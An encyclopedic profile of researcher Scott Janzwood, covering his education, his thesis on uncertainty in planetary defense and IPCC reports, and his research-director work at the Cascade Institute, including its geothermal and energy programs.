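# Scott Janzwood: his education, research and work at the Cascade Institute

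## Education and early work, 2012 to 2021

Scott Janzwood is a Canadian researcher who studies how scientists and policymakers work together on global catastrophic risks and deal with uncertainty about them. He is Research Director of the Cascade Institute, a research centre on converging global crises at Royal Roads University in British Columbia. According to the institute's profile *Scott Janzwood*, he leads the development and management of its research programs and projects.

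A global catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a worldwide scale, such as the impact of a large asteroid. These events are rare or unprecedented, so experts have little evidence for estimating their probability, whereas life insurers have mortality tables. Experts often face deep uncertainty, which means that they do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works or how probable its outcomes are. For example, no one has observed how societies respond to four degrees of warming. Experts who start from different assumptions reach different answers, and there is no accepted way to combine them into one probability.

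Janzwood approaches these problems through complexity science, the study of systems whose many interacting parts produce feedback, tipping points and effects out of proportion to their causes. In a financial boom, for example, rising prices attract buyers, and their buying pushes prices up further. A small piece of bad news can then lead some of them to sell, which lowers prices and prompts more selling, until the market has fallen much further than the news alone would justify.

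### Degrees

Janzwood earned a BA in political science at the University of Western Ontario in 2012 and an MA in global governance at the Balsillie School of International Affairs, in Waterloo, Ontario, in 2015. Both dates come from the school's profile *Scott Janzwood*. He was already studying uncertainty as a master's student, when he examined how econometric climate change models, which apply statistical methods to economic data, manage risk and uncertainty.

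His doctorate, also in global governance, is from the University of Waterloo. The university's record for his thesis, *Supporting uncertain policy decisions for global catastrophic risks* (2021), lists Thomas Homer-Dixon as the advisor and the Balsillie School as the department, so "Balsillie PhD" and "Waterloo PhD" refer to the same degree.

Scott Janzwood's doctorate could easily be confused with that of Amy Janzwood, with whom he has published. She completed a PhD in political science and environmental studies at the University of Toronto in 2020, according to McGill University's profile *Amy Janzwood*. Her doctorate is about the politics of oil sands pipelines. His is neither from Toronto nor in political science. The rest of her record is similar to his. Her *Curriculum vitae* (2023) lists a BA in political science from King's University College at Western (2013), an MA in global governance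 from the Balsillie School (2014) and, from 2022, a fellowship at the Cascade Institute.

Homer-Dixon is the other likely source of confusion, because he spent much of his career at Toronto. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2024), he directed research there from 1990, joined the faculty in 1993 and moved to Waterloo in 2008. He left four years before Janzwood finished his first degree.

### Two articles from 2014

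The earliest publications in the Balsillie School's list appeared before Janzwood completed his master's degree. The International Relations and Security Network published "The Russia-Ukraine Conflict: Cyber and Information Warfare in a Regional Context", written with T. Maurer, on October 17, 2014. *Slate* published "War of the Words", written with E. Schneider, on December 9.

Both publications are under the surname Janz, so a search for "Janzwood" could easily miss them. The Balsillie School lists them among his selected publications, which is good evidence that they are his. He did not return to cyber conflict in his doctoral work.

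### Homer-Dixon and complexity research at Waterloo

Homer-Dixon earned his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1989. At Toronto he led international projects on the links between environmental stress and violence in developing countries, according to the University of Waterloo's profile *Thomas Homer-Dixon*. His interest in complexity also goes back to those years. He lists a Toronto undergraduate course called "Social Adaptation to Complex Change" and a 2005 lecture in Stockholm, "Ingenuity Theory: Adapting to Complexity".

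From 2008 to 2018 he held a chair in global systems at the Balsillie School, and from 2011 to 2018 he taught graduate courses at Waterloo, including "Complexity and Global Governance". He was still a Waterloo professor when Janzwood finished in 2021, and by then he was also running the Cascade Institute, which he had founded in 2020.

He was also the founding director of the Waterloo Institute for Complexity and Innovation (WICI), from 2009 to 2014, and its associate director until 2016. WICI exists to connect people who study complex systems in different departments. In WICI's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), its director at the time, Dawn Parker, described it as "member-led and member-driven". It is a small operation, with an annual operating budget of between $60,000 and $100,000, according to its ten-year review of January 2021. By then it had hosted 89 talks, 31 workshops and five conferences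 or symposia, and its membership had grown from 22 to 147.

The argument for such an institute is that financial crises, pandemics and spikes in food prices cut across academic disciplines. An epidemiologist can model how a disease spreads but may know little about how a lockdown affects food supply, or how hunger then affects people's willingness to stay at home. WICI aims to give researchers a shared set of concepts, such as feedback and sudden flips between stable states, and then to ask whether an insight from one field applies to another. WICI's own officers wrote the review, so it is not an independent test of whether this approach works, but its lists of members and awards are the best evidence of what Janzwood did there.

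WICI's records show that Janzwood took part as a student, not as an employee. WICI listed him in 2020 as a student member, a category open to people working toward a degree on a topic relevant to complexity. It gave him travel awards of $1,000 in 2017 and $500 in 2018. He is not among the five people in its table of graduate students hired for institutional projects over the previous three years. The Balsillie School's statement that WICI "shaped" his approach to the relations between science and policy is consistent with this.

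The school and the Cascade Institute both use the same word about a second body, the Complexity Working Group at the University of Waterloo. This group's activities are harder to establish, because WICI's review describes six working and reading groups at the university and none of them has that name. The nearest match is "Complexity, Networks and Organizations", in which graduate students and faculty presented research, discussed journal papers and held workshops on new methods. The Complexity Working Group may have been similar, or it may have run outside WICI.

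Janzwood's part in the Ideological Conflict Project, which Homer-Dixon led from 2012 to 2020, is clearer. The project combined complex-systems methods with cognitive science, history and political science to study how political ideologies hold together and change. One of the team's tools was the cognitive-affective map, a diagram of the concepts in a person's view of a dispute, the links between them and the emotional charge of each concept. Two opponents who compare their maps may find that they attach different feelings to the same word. WICI had already produced Empathica, a program based on these maps, in the hope that more mutual understanding would help people out of an impasse.

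The Balsillie School lists Janzwood as an affiliated researcher on the project. WICI also names him as one of eight people who contributed to the design of Valence, software that the project developed. The others included Homer-Dixon, the philosopher Paul Thagard and Jinelle Piereder, another doctoral candidate at the Balsillie School. The work on Valence dates from January 2021 or earlier.

Janzwood also designed an introductory undergraduate course on complex systems. The Cascade Institute says he taught it and the Balsillie School says he co-taught it, but neither gives a year. The Balsillie School's version is more specific and probably safer.

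### Oxford, 2017 and 2018

Both WICI travel awards helped pay for trips to Oxford. In 2017 Janzwood presented his work at the annual workshop on Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty, held that year at the Oxford Martin School. Researchers in that field look for policies that would work tolerably well across many possible futures, because they do not trust any single forecast enough to plan around it. The subject became a main theme of his doctorate.

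The second award, $500 in 2018, went toward travel costs for a visiting fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The Balsillie School calls his role there "Visiting Researcher". It is not clear how long he stayed.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the institute in 2005 to study large questions about the future of civilization. Anders Sandberg, one of its longest-serving researchers, tells its history in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), which he warns is neither unbiased nor complete. He writes that three interests emerged in the early years: technologies that could change the human condition, catastrophic and existential risks, and how to think well about such uncertain subjects. A 2008 conference and a book on global catastrophic risk helped turn the second interest into an academic field.

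The second and third interests match Janzwood's. By 2018 the institute was better known for its work on the safety and governance of artificial intelligence, but the profiles from his doctoral years mention climate change, infectious disease and near-Earth objects, not AI.

### From the carbon price to the thesis

In 2019 Janzwood published two pieces on more immediate policy questions. He wrote one of them, "'Mainstreaming' foresight program development in the public sector", with Piereder for the journal *Foresight*. Foresight programs are the units and exercises through which governments try to prepare for several possible futures.

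*Redrawing the Battle Lines in the Fight Over Canada's Price on Carbon* (Janzwood and Janzwood, 2019) is a public commentary on the dispute over carbon pricing, published online by OpenCanada. Amy Janzwood's curriculum vitae dates the article March 14, but the Balsillie School and the University of Toronto's Munk School both date it March 19. She was a research associate at the Munk School at the time. The school's listing also names Scott Janzwood, who has no degree from the University of Toronto.

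In the same year he received $35,000 from the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council (SSHRC), the Canadian government's funder for those fields. CanCOVID's *Unreliable oracles* entry gives the project's full title as "Unreliable oracles: model-based decision support and the governance of global catastrophic risk". Decision support is work by experts that reduces or communicates uncertainty for decision-makers. Computer models can serve that purpose, and the title suggests concern about how far people should rely on them.

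The money may have been one year of his Joseph-Armand Bombardier scholarship, an SSHRC award for graduate students that the Balsillie School lists among his honours. Amy Janzwood received $105,000 under the same scheme for 2016 to 2019, or $35,000 a year. The school also lists an Ontario Graduate Scholarship, a President's Graduate Scholarship and a Balsillie Doctoral Fellowship among his awards.

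The plan for Janzwood's thesis seems to have changed during his doctorate. In a profile from his time as a doctoral candidate, the Earth System Governance Project, a network of researchers on environmental governance, described a dissertation on how research priorities and agendas are set in infectious disease, climate and planetary defense. Planetary defense means finding, tracking and preparing to deflect asteroids and comets that could hit Earth. The finished thesis has no case study of infectious disease. It consists of three articles, one on the concept of uncertainty, one on NASA's planetary defense mission and one on how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change communicates uncertainty, a topic missing from the earlier description.

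Janzwood defended the thesis on May 6, 2021. The Balsillie School of International Affairs' notice *PhD Dissertation Defence* (2021) lists Homer-Dixon as advisor and Jason Thistlethwaite and Vanessa Schweizer of Waterloo as committee members, along with Sandberg, whose first name it misspells as "Andres". The external examiner was James Wilsdon, a science policy scholar at the University of Sheffield.

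The committee had ties to places where Janzwood had worked. Schweizer was WICI's director by January 2021. Sandberg had been at the Future of Humanity Institute since 2007, and he may have joined the committee as a result of Janzwood's visit there, though no record confirms it. Their research interests were also close. The University of Oxford's profile *Anders Sandberg* lists him as senior researcher, from 2013, on a collaboration with the insurer Amlin about the "systemic risk of risk modelling", the danger that arises when many firms rely on the same models. This is close to the subject of "Unreliable oracles".

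The sources do not make clear which committee member was the "internal/external" examiner, a label normally given to someone from the same university but a different department. It was probably Schweizer. The defence notice and the school's later message of congratulation each print the label between two names, and only Schweizer's name is next to it in both. She also fits the usual meaning, as a Waterloo professor from outside the Balsillie School, while Sandberg, at Oxford, does not.

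The Balsillie School confirmed in that message that Janzwood had successfully defended his thesis. He submitted it to the University of Waterloo on the day of the defence, and the university released it on May 14, 2021, with no embargo.

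## Studies of uncertainty at NASA and the IPCC

Janzwood published all three articles of his thesis in journals, and the Cascade Institute lists them on its website. The article in *Risk Analysis* (2022) is a conceptual analysis of uncertainty. The one in *Research Policy* (2021) is a case study of how NASA sets priorities for asteroid research. For *Climatic Change* (2020), he counted terms and interviewed authors to learn how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) describes uncertainty.

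In the thesis, Janzwood treats the NASA and IPCC studies as examples of two kinds of decision support. NASA's asteroid research reduces uncertainty, and IPCC reports communicate it.

### Knowledge deficits and confidence deficits

Researchers who build models for policymakers often classify uncertainty by location, level and nature. In a forecast of sea level, for example, location is the part of the analysis that is uncertain, such as the measurements of an ice sheet or the equations for how ice breaks up. Level is how severe the uncertainty is. Modellers may be able to give a probability for each outcome, or they may only be able to list possible outcomes. Nature is whether the uncertainty comes from chance or ignorance.

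Janzwood calls this scheme the "W&H framework". It comes from the 2003 paper *Defining uncertainty*, which defines uncertainty as "any deviation from the unachievable ideal of completely deterministic knowledge", or a shortfall in what people know.

Janzwood's main objection is that the framework has no clear and consistent theory of knowledge behind it and mixes two views of probability without reconciling them. Frequentists define probability as how often something happens over many repetitions, while Bayesians define it as how strongly a person believes something, a belief the person revises as evidence comes in. The difference matters for global catastrophic risks because there is no long series of catastrophes to count.

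Janzwood takes the Bayesian side, arguing that uncertainty is a mental phenomenon that arises from "confidence deficits". He considers the usual talk of "knowledge deficits" ill-defined. One problem is that nobody can measure a knowledge deficit without knowing how much there is to know. It is easier to find out how confident someone is in a particular claim. He is also surprised that the usual framework leaves out the word "confidence", which experts in many fields now use to describe uncertainty.

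An asteroid can show how the two ideas come apart. This is an illustration with invented numbers, not an example of Janzwood's. Suppose that astronomers discover an asteroid that will cross Earth's path in ten years. Their first observations show only that it will pass somewhere along a line a million kilometres long, and Earth is on that line. If every point on the line is equally probable, the probability of an impact is Earth's diameter divided by the length of the line:

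12,700 km ÷ 1,000,000 km ≈ 1.3%

More observations shorten the line to 200,000 kilometres. Earth is still on it, so the probability rises to about 6%. When the line is 50,000 kilometres long, the probability is about 25%. A few more nights may then show that Earth is not on the line, in which case the probability drops to zero.

The astronomers' knowledge deficit shrinks at every step, but their confidence that the asteroid will miss falls from almost 99% to 75% before it recovers. A government deciding whether to build a deflection mission needs to know how confident they are that it will miss. The example also shows that a confidence deficit is always about a particular claim. The same observations make astronomers more confident about where the asteroid will be and, for a while, less confident that it will miss.

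Janzwood also develops the idea of reducibility, which is how much an uncertainty could shrink with further research. He thinks theorists have neglected it, and in the thesis he proposes several levels of it. In the asteroid example, telescope time can remove nearly all the uncertainty about the path, but uncertainty about how governments would react to a 6% warning is much harder to reduce. It therefore makes sense to fund research on the path, while it may be better to prepare for several possible reactions.

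The thesis also challenges the usual division of uncertainty by its nature. In *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), the National Academies give the usual view that aleatory uncertainty comes from inherent randomness, as in a coin flip, and epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. A common Bayesian reply is that someone who knew the exact force and angle of the flip could predict the result, so the coin's apparent randomness is also a lack of knowledge.

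Janzwood doubts that the division is useful and proposes another, based on complexity science, which sets human systems apart because they are "reflexive", meaning that people react to predictions about themselves. If depositors hear that a bank may fail, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure, whereas predicting an asteroid's orbit does not change it. Defenders of the older division can answer that it helps analysts see which uncertainties more data could remove. Sorting uncertainties by reducibility seems to help with this equally well, without requiring anyone to decide whether chance is real.

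It is less clear how far he wants to take the Bayesian view. He proposes rules for when experts may put a number on an uncertainty, but a strict Bayesian can put a number on any belief.

### How NASA sets priorities for asteroid research

In the NASA article, Janzwood studies how "mission-oriented" organizations, which do research to help solve a public problem, decide which uncertainties are worth reducing on a limited public budget. The benefits of their research are difficult to estimate. For example, an asteroid survey that finds nothing on course for Earth gives governments a good reason not to pay for a deflection mission, but no one can point to damage that the survey prevented.

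His framework combines decision analysis, a formal method for choosing under uncertainty, with the organizational and political influences on research funding. Its stages run from problem definition to project selection. In decision analysis generally, the steps in between are to set objectives, list the options, estimate their effects and compare them. Janzwood found that organizational and political factors interacted with every stage at NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office. If only technical considerations mattered, an agency would use these steps to choose the projects that reduced the most important uncertainties most cost-effectively.

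Events outside his study show how this can happen. The problem's definition depends partly on Congress, which told NASA to survey hazardous asteroids larger than 140 metres by 2020. The survey was still incomplete in 2021, according to the American Foreign Policy Council's *Clarifying the Planetary Defense Mission*. Even a survey that met Congress's target could miss smaller objects that can do harm. The meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 was 18 metres across and injured more than 1,000 people, according to *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2025).

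Research objectives depend on who will use the results. In 2008 Congress asked the Executive Office of the President to recommend which agency should protect the United States from an approaching object and carry out a deflection. According to the American Foreign Policy Council, no administration had responded by 2021. So NASA was doing research for a decision that no agency clearly had the authority to make.

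The office's place within NASA may affect how managers compare options. NASA (2023) dates its research on near-Earth objects to 1998, but it created the office only in 2016 and put it under the Planetary Science Division. Projects to protect people may have to compete there with missions for scientific discovery.

Budget pressure continues after NASA selects a project. In 2019 NASA expected NEO Surveyor, a space telescope for finding asteroids, to cost $600 million. By the time it approved the telescope's development, the estimate was $1.2 billion. The Space Review reported that the estimate rose partly because NASA had stretched out the schedule, which saved money in the short term but raised the total cost.

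Janzwood's case study can show that such influences exist and how they work within one office, but not how common they are or how much they would matter in another agency. He also uses the case to illustrate his framework, which is a weaker test than predicting an agency's choices and then checking the predictions. Asteroids are also an unusual catastrophic risk because telescopes can settle much of the uncertainty, whereas an agency that studies pandemics has to deal with human behaviour at every stage. Janzwood himself discusses how far the lessons apply elsewhere.

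### How IPCC authors describe uncertainty

The IPCC assesses published climate research for governments. Separate teams write its chapters, so it gives them fixed terms for uncertainty to keep "likely" from meaning one thing in one chapter and something else in the next. The 2010 guidance has three scales:

- Evidence and agreement. Authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among scientists as low, medium or high.
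- Confidence. Authors combine those two ratings into one of five levels, from "very low" to "very high".
- Likelihood. Authors choose from ten terms, each with its own range of probabilities. "Very likely" means 90–100%, and "more likely than not" means 50–100%.

Janzwood counted these terms in the three special reports that the IPCC published in 2018 and 2019. In 2017, Mach and colleagues had made a similar count, but only in the summaries of two earlier assessments. Janzwood also counted the terms in the chapters, which let him see what authors left out of the summaries. The shares below are for the summaries for policymakers, the part that most readers see.

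| Special report | Confidence terms | Evidence and agreement terms |
|---|---|---|
| Global Warming of 1.5°C (2018) | 79.4% | 0% |
| Climate Change and Land (2019) | 93.6% | 1.5% |
| The Ocean and Cryosphere in a Changing Climate (2019) | 98.5% | 0.5% |

He puts the share of likelihood terms in the 2018 summary at 6.4%. The figures for that report add up to about 86%, so either one of them is wrong or some terms fall outside the three scales. The trend toward confidence terms is still clear. Uncertainty terms overall have also become more frequent, rising from an average of 4.3 per page in the summaries of the 2007 Fourth Assessment Report to about 11 per page in the summaries of both 2019 reports.

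Janzwood's most important finding is probably that terms signaling low certainty are fairly common in the chapters but almost disappear from the summaries. A minister who reads only the summary therefore sees the science presented as more certain than it is in the chapters. Authors told him they did this on purpose because space is short and governments want to hear what scientists know. The full reports can be quite cautious. *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* counted terms in the physical science volume of the Fifth Assessment Report and found that the average level of confidence was only medium.

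The choice of scale also depends on who is writing. In the 2018 report, a single chapter had 71% of the likelihood terms and 42% of the authors with experience in Working Group I, the IPCC's physical science group. These scientists often use models that produce numbers, while authors who study social impacts have fewer numbers to work with.

Janzwood interviewed 14 people to find out what authors meant by the terms. Twelve had helped write four chapters of the two 2019 reports, and two were members of the IPCC Bureau, which trains and supports authors. He contacted every lead author of those chapters and interviewed everyone who replied, so authors with strong views on the subject may be overrepresented. Only two of the 14 had worked on a Working Group I report.

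Most interviewees thought the system was reasonable on paper, but they disagreed about how to use it. For example, one IPCC finding is that the extent of Arctic sea ice has "very likely" decreased in every month of the year. This could mean that the IPCC authors are at least 90% sure of the decrease. It could also mean that a particular study found a decrease in at least 90% of its observations or model runs, in which case the IPCC authors might still doubt the study. Most interviewees took likelihood terms in the second sense, but one treated "very likely" and "very confident" as equivalent in practice. They also disagreed about whether a likelihood term needs a confidence term beside it.

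Authors were also divided over how to turn evidence and agreement into confidence. Most used the grid in the guidance to convert one into the other. Two felt that a confidence term adds a personal commitment, which one of them called "owning" the assessment. Janzwood is not persuaded, and he seems right, because an author who calls evidence "robust" has already made a personal judgement about how much research is enough and how good it is.

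Authors were unsure even which sentences needed an uncertainty term, and some teams wrote their text first and added terms at the end. Others used "likely" in its everyday sense without noticing. Authors blamed time pressure above all, because most did IPCC work on top of their normal jobs, often on evenings and weekends.

Janzwood recommends that the IPCC tell authors to connect each likelihood term to the study or model behind it, and to use such a term only when they have high confidence in that model. Authors would then separately state their confidence in the finding. He also recommends that each chapter team decide at the start how to convert evidence and agreement into a confidence level, and publish its rule in the chapter. He wants training with examples from each author's field, an extra review editor to check the terms, and more support from authors' employers, such as lighter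 teaching loads.

Janzwood's *Risk Analysis* article describes uncertainty in Bayesian terms, in which confidence is a kind of probability. This fits awkwardly with his advice that the IPCC keep confidence and probability apart. He wanted changes that the IPCC could make before it finished its Sixth Assessment Report, so he set the philosophical dispute aside and supported a larger reform later.

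### Later evidence on the IPCC's terms

Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) studied similar questions with a survey in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*. They contacted IPCC authors in 2018, and 346 people opened the survey, though many skipped questions. The paper cites Janzwood's interviews but describes his interviewees as Fifth Assessment Report authors, although he chose them for their work on the 2019 special reports.

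The survey supports his finding that disciplines differ. Among physical scientists, 81% said they followed the guidance always or very frequently, compared with 53% of social scientists and 50% of engineers. The figure for physical scientists is less reliable because only 16 answered. The survey also shows that authors find it harder to convert robust evidence into a confidence level when agreement is low. In that case 14% declined to choose a level, compared with 3% when agreement was high.

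Janzwood wants the guidance to state that likelihood and confidence are separate, but another result suggests that clearer wording may not be enough to stop people from blending them. Kause and colleagues asked experts what range of probabilities they associated with a term such as "likely". The experts gave wider ranges when the term came with "medium confidence" than when it came with "high confidence". The confidence level should not change the range if the two are separate, so even IPCC authors seem to blend them.

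In *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (2023), the philosopher Corey Dethier cites Janzwood as evidence of the confusion but raises a different difficulty. He shows that the IPCC's likelihoods come from both frequentist and Bayesian statistics, sometimes for the same quantity. For the warming that humans caused by 2010–2019, a Bayesian study gave a range of 0.89–1.17°C and a frequentist study gave 0.92–1.30°C. The IPCC's "likely" range, 0.8–1.3°C, was the smallest range in tenths of a degree that covered the ranges from these two studies and a third. Janzwood's advice to connect a likelihood to the model behind it would be hard to follow here, because no single model produced the range.

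Dethier also reported that no proposed reform had won enough support to replace the existing practice. The IPCC left its 2010 guidance unchanged for the Sixth Assessment Report and is now working on the seventh. The IPCC (2026) announced that experts would review the first draft of the Working Group I volume from August 10 to October 2, 2026. It is unclear whether that draft follows the 2010 guidance or a revised version.

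### Foresight programs in government

*"Mainstreaming" foresight program development in the public sector* (2019), which Janzwood wrote with Jinelle Piereder, is separate from his thesis but also concerns how governments use expert work about an uncertain future. Janzwood and Piereder wanted a way to judge how mature a foresight program is and to help its managers improve it. They reviewed the research on such programs and analyzed its publication patterns. They also worked for 18 months with a fairly new program in one government department in an OECD country, and carried out three rounds of interviews.

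They found that less mature programs focus on outputs such as reports and have little connection to government policymaking. Such a program might publish a good study of future labour shortages months after the department had settled its immigration plan. More mature programs also work to get people to take part, and they time their work for points in the policy process when it can make a difference.

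Janzwood and Piereder treat a government department as a complex adaptive system, in which people and rules adjust to one another and a change in one place can meet resistance elsewhere. They also draw on gender mainstreaming, the effort to make officials consider gender in all their policy work instead of leaving it to a specialist unit. They advise pursuing technical, structural and cultural change at the same time. For example, a manager might teach staff to write scenarios, secure a regular place for foresight in planning meetings and persuade senior officials that it is worth their time. They recommend taking small steps and adjusting along the way.

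The advice is sensible, but the interviews come from a collaboration with one young program, so they are better evidence of the obstacles a new program faces than of what makes an established one succeed.

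## Posts and responsibilities at the Cascade Institute

By late 2022 Janzwood was Research Director of the Cascade Institute, which his doctoral supervisor, Homer-Dixon, had founded in 2020. He manages research there, and had earlier studied how NASA, another organization with a public mission, chooses its research projects.

### The institute and its funders

Homer-Dixon became the institute's director on January 1, 2020. He writes in an article for Royal Roads University that he left Waterloo that day to take the job, although he still held the title of professor there in 2021. The institute soon had six researchers in different parts of Canada, but he does not name them, so it is unclear whether Janzwood, then a doctoral student, was one.

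The COVID-19 pandemic began within weeks, and the institute built two new programs around it. One studied how the pandemic could destabilize the economy, energy and food systems one after another. The other looked for chances to change social norms quickly while the pandemic was unsettling people's beliefs.

The institute is a registered charity affiliated with Royal Roads University, according to the Cascade Institute's *Media Kit*. Four of the seven board members listed in its *Institute Origins* are Royal Roads executives, including the president, Philip Steenkamp. The others are Frances Westley, an emeritus professor at Waterloo; Toby Shannan, a former chief operating officer of Shopify; and Peter Robinson, a former head of the retailer Mountain Equipment Co-op.

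The institute thanks 21 supporters, including the Canada First Research Excellence Fund (a federal program), the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, Founders Pledge, and the Grantham, Ivey and McConnell foundations. Several of them also backed its geothermal work. The institute does not say how much each gave, so it is hard to tell which matter most.

### The theory behind its research

The institute takes its name partly from Cascadia, the Pacific coast region where it has its offices, and partly from cascades of change, in which one small change sets off many more, as when fertilizer pollution suddenly fills a lake with toxic algae. It looks for small, well-placed interventions that could start beneficial cascades. Its examples include the fall of one Soviet-bloc government after another and the fairly sudden shift in attitudes toward smoking and gay marriage in many countries.

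The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave a well-known example of how a small change can have such a large effect. In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. One person needs no others, another needs one, another needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and soon all 100 are rioting. But if the person who needed one other rioter needs two instead, no one follows the first person.

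The two crowds would look almost identical to an observer. This is the main difficulty with the institute's plan, and the institute admits that the best places to intervene are usually invisible. People recognized its examples of good cascades afterward, so the examples are evidence that such cascades happen, but not that researchers can find the right intervention in advance.

To narrow the search, the institute groups worldviews, institutions and technologies into "WIT sets". A worldview is a network of beliefs and values, usually with strong emotions attached. Institutions are a community's rules, from written laws to unwritten norms, and technologies are tools for solving problems. The institute argues that the three support one another, so it is hard to change one without changing the others.

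Its main example is the private car. Many people in Western countries believe in personal freedom and independence, and this belief and partly free markets support each other. Cars give people a lot of freedom to move around, so the belief makes cars more attractive, and driving strengthens the belief. A government that treats driving only as a transport problem may therefore meet more resistance than it expects. For instance, some drivers may see higher parking fees as an attack on their freedom, even if the bus would be cheaper and just as fast.

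Homer-Dixon's article also describes how a change might spread from one part of a set to the others. For example, the school strikes over climate change could shift people's beliefs and emotions and lead to mass political action. Investors might then see fossil fuel assets as riskier and move their money into carbon-free energy. Each step is plausible, but the change stops spreading if any step fails.

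The institute compares a WIT set to a gene because it carries information through time and survives only if it fits its environment. It says research has shown these sets to be the main "unit of selection" in the evolution of societies, and cites one 2009 paper. In his article, Homer-Dixon more cautiously calls the idea that societies are organized around such sets an assumption. That seems the better description, because it is fairly clear where a gene begins and ends, but much less clear whether suburbs, highways and oil companies belong to the same set as the car. The car example is useful without the comparison to genes.

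### When Janzwood joined

The available records don't show when Janzwood joined the institute or whether he held another post there first. The earliest dated page that lists him as Research Director is for a geothermal report dated May 27, 2022, but the page presents version 2.0 of the report, so the institute may have added or updated the note about him later.

An opinion article he wrote for the National Observer, a Canadian news outlet, is better evidence. The note at the end lists him as research director, and the Cascade Institute dates the article to November 11, 2022. He therefore probably had the job within 18 months of defending his thesis, and may have had it much sooner.

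### The programs he manages

According to his Cascade Institute profile, Janzwood's job covers the institute's research programs. The table shows the main programs and who works on them, as listed on the institute's *Team* page in 2026.

| Program | Subject | Staff and resident fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Polycrisis | Crises in several global systems that are causally entangled | Michael Lawrence, Megan Shipman, Chris Collins, Simone Philpot, Kasra Motlaghzadeh |
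| Ultradeep geothermal | Heat and electricity from rock more than 5 km underground | Peter Massie, Rebecca Pearce, Emily Smejkal, Gordon Brasnett |
| Scale-up and acceleration | Ways to speed up the spread of clean energy | Simone Philpot, Kasra Motlaghzadeh, Shandell Houlden |
| Democracy and anti-polarization | Causes of polarization and ways to strengthen democracy | Shandell Houlden, Jaigris Hodson |

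Another researcher, Katherine Matos, works for all the programs. The institute's media kit lists democracy and anti-polarization as separate programs, but the staff list uses only the name "Democracy". The institute also has a program on permafrost carbon.

In the geothermal program, Massie directs the Geothermal Energy Office in Ottawa, Pearce leads the science and Smejkal leads the policy work. The staff list shows fellows but no director for the other programs, so Janzwood may supervise them more directly. The institute does not publish an organization chart that would show whether he does.

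He also has a part in hiring. The institute listed him as the contact for questions in *The Cascade Institute at Royal Roads University is hiring a Research Team*, a notice that seems to date from early 2024. It was looking for a team lead and two fellows to work on energy systems. They would study, among other things, how to spread local energy innovations and, in keeping with the institute's theory, how to shift polarized beliefs about climate policy.

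The scale-up program faces a conflict between speed and fairness. In its 2025 *Call for Applications*, the institute sought a fellow to work out how energy innovation could be both fast and just. For example, a government could build a power line sooner by skipping talks with communities along the route, but those communities might then bear the burdens and get few of the benefits.

### His work on energy

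Janzwood co-authored one of the institute's geothermal reports, *Deep Geothermal Superpower* (Graham, Quigley, Janzwood and Homer-Dixon, 2022). *Deep Geothermal Superpower* argues that Canada can and should become a world leader in deep enhanced geothermal systems.

Most geothermal plants need natural hot water or steam within a few kilometres of the surface. In an enhanced system, engineers make a reservoir by drilling into hot, dry rock, fracturing it and pumping fluid through the fractures. The fluid comes back up hot enough to heat buildings or generate electricity. Rock is hot almost everywhere if you drill deep enough, so the method could in principle work far from volcanoes and hot springs. The main obstacle is the cost of drilling, and Graham and colleagues want Canada to create strong incentives to reduce it.

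Janzwood's role in the institute's next large geothermal report, *Ultradeep Geothermal Research and Action Roadmap* (Gall, Lovekin and colleagues, 2024), is less clear. The report lists him under "Authors and contributors", but he is not one of the four authors credited in its citation and on the Cascade Institute's *Ultradeep Geothermal* page. He was probably a contributor, so the report's findings are better credited to those four.

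In the roadmap, Gall and colleagues estimate that Canada could generate 77 gigawatts, equal to half its installed capacity in 2021, from one percent of the heat between 4 and 7.5 kilometres underground. They propose four test sites at up to $125 million each and $50 million for laboratories, or $550 million in total. The Cascade Institute's unsigned position paper, *Deep geothermal superpower*, makes the same proposal and suggests that governments and private investors split the cost about evenly.

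The position paper predicts that drilling costs can fall by half within a decade. Gall and colleagues put drilling at 40 to 60 percent of a geothermal project's cost, so halving that cost would make a project 20 to 30 percent cheaper. That would help at the best sites, but they think drilling must become about ten times faster before geothermal power can work almost anywhere. The institute's larger hopes therefore depend on much more progress than it predicts for the next decade. The institute is now the secretariat for a national geothermal roadmap, with federal support.

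In the National Observer article, which he wrote alone, Janzwood argues that Canada cannot reach net-zero emissions by 2050 with existing technology, because demand for electricity may double or triple as transport, heating and industry switch to it. He wants rapid construction of wind and solar power along with "big bets" on small modular nuclear reactors, ultradeep geothermal, fusion and much better batteries.

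This is a sensible way to act under deep uncertainty, since no one knows which technology will succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the four has a 30% chance and that their chances are independent. The probability that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%

In practice, the chances are not fully independent, because one government could cut funding for all four at once. Janzwood argues for several bets but gives no probabilities or costs, so he doesn't show how large each bet should be.

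Janzwood says he is one of the environmentalists who worry that new technology will distract from building what already works. But he argues that spending everything on immediate emissions cuts would be like failing to save for retirement. He is more concerned that politicians can pay attention to only one or two climate solutions at a time, and suggests a "Canadian green industrial strategy" that would cover both immediate cuts and new technology.

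Janzwood overstates his case when he writes that there is "no point" in cutting emissions now if the harder cuts after 2035 fail. Warming depends on the total amount of carbon dioxide emitted, so early cuts reduce the damage even if later ones never come. A reader who commented on the article made a similar objection, and also argued that storage and longer transmission lines would let wind and solar contribute much more. The second point is more serious because Janzwood's case depends on a need for new sources of steady power.

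The article's headline limits the claim to "politically feasible" pathways. Janzwood sets aside large new dams and conventional reactors in Canada because they have little public support, although engineers know how to build both. If public opinion changed, Canada might not need a breakthrough, but he argues that relying on dams and reactors would not work worldwide.

The 2022 Cascade Institute report "14 Lessons for Social Movement Success" is by Amy Janzwood, not Scott Janzwood, according to her 2024 curriculum vitae.

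### Other affiliations

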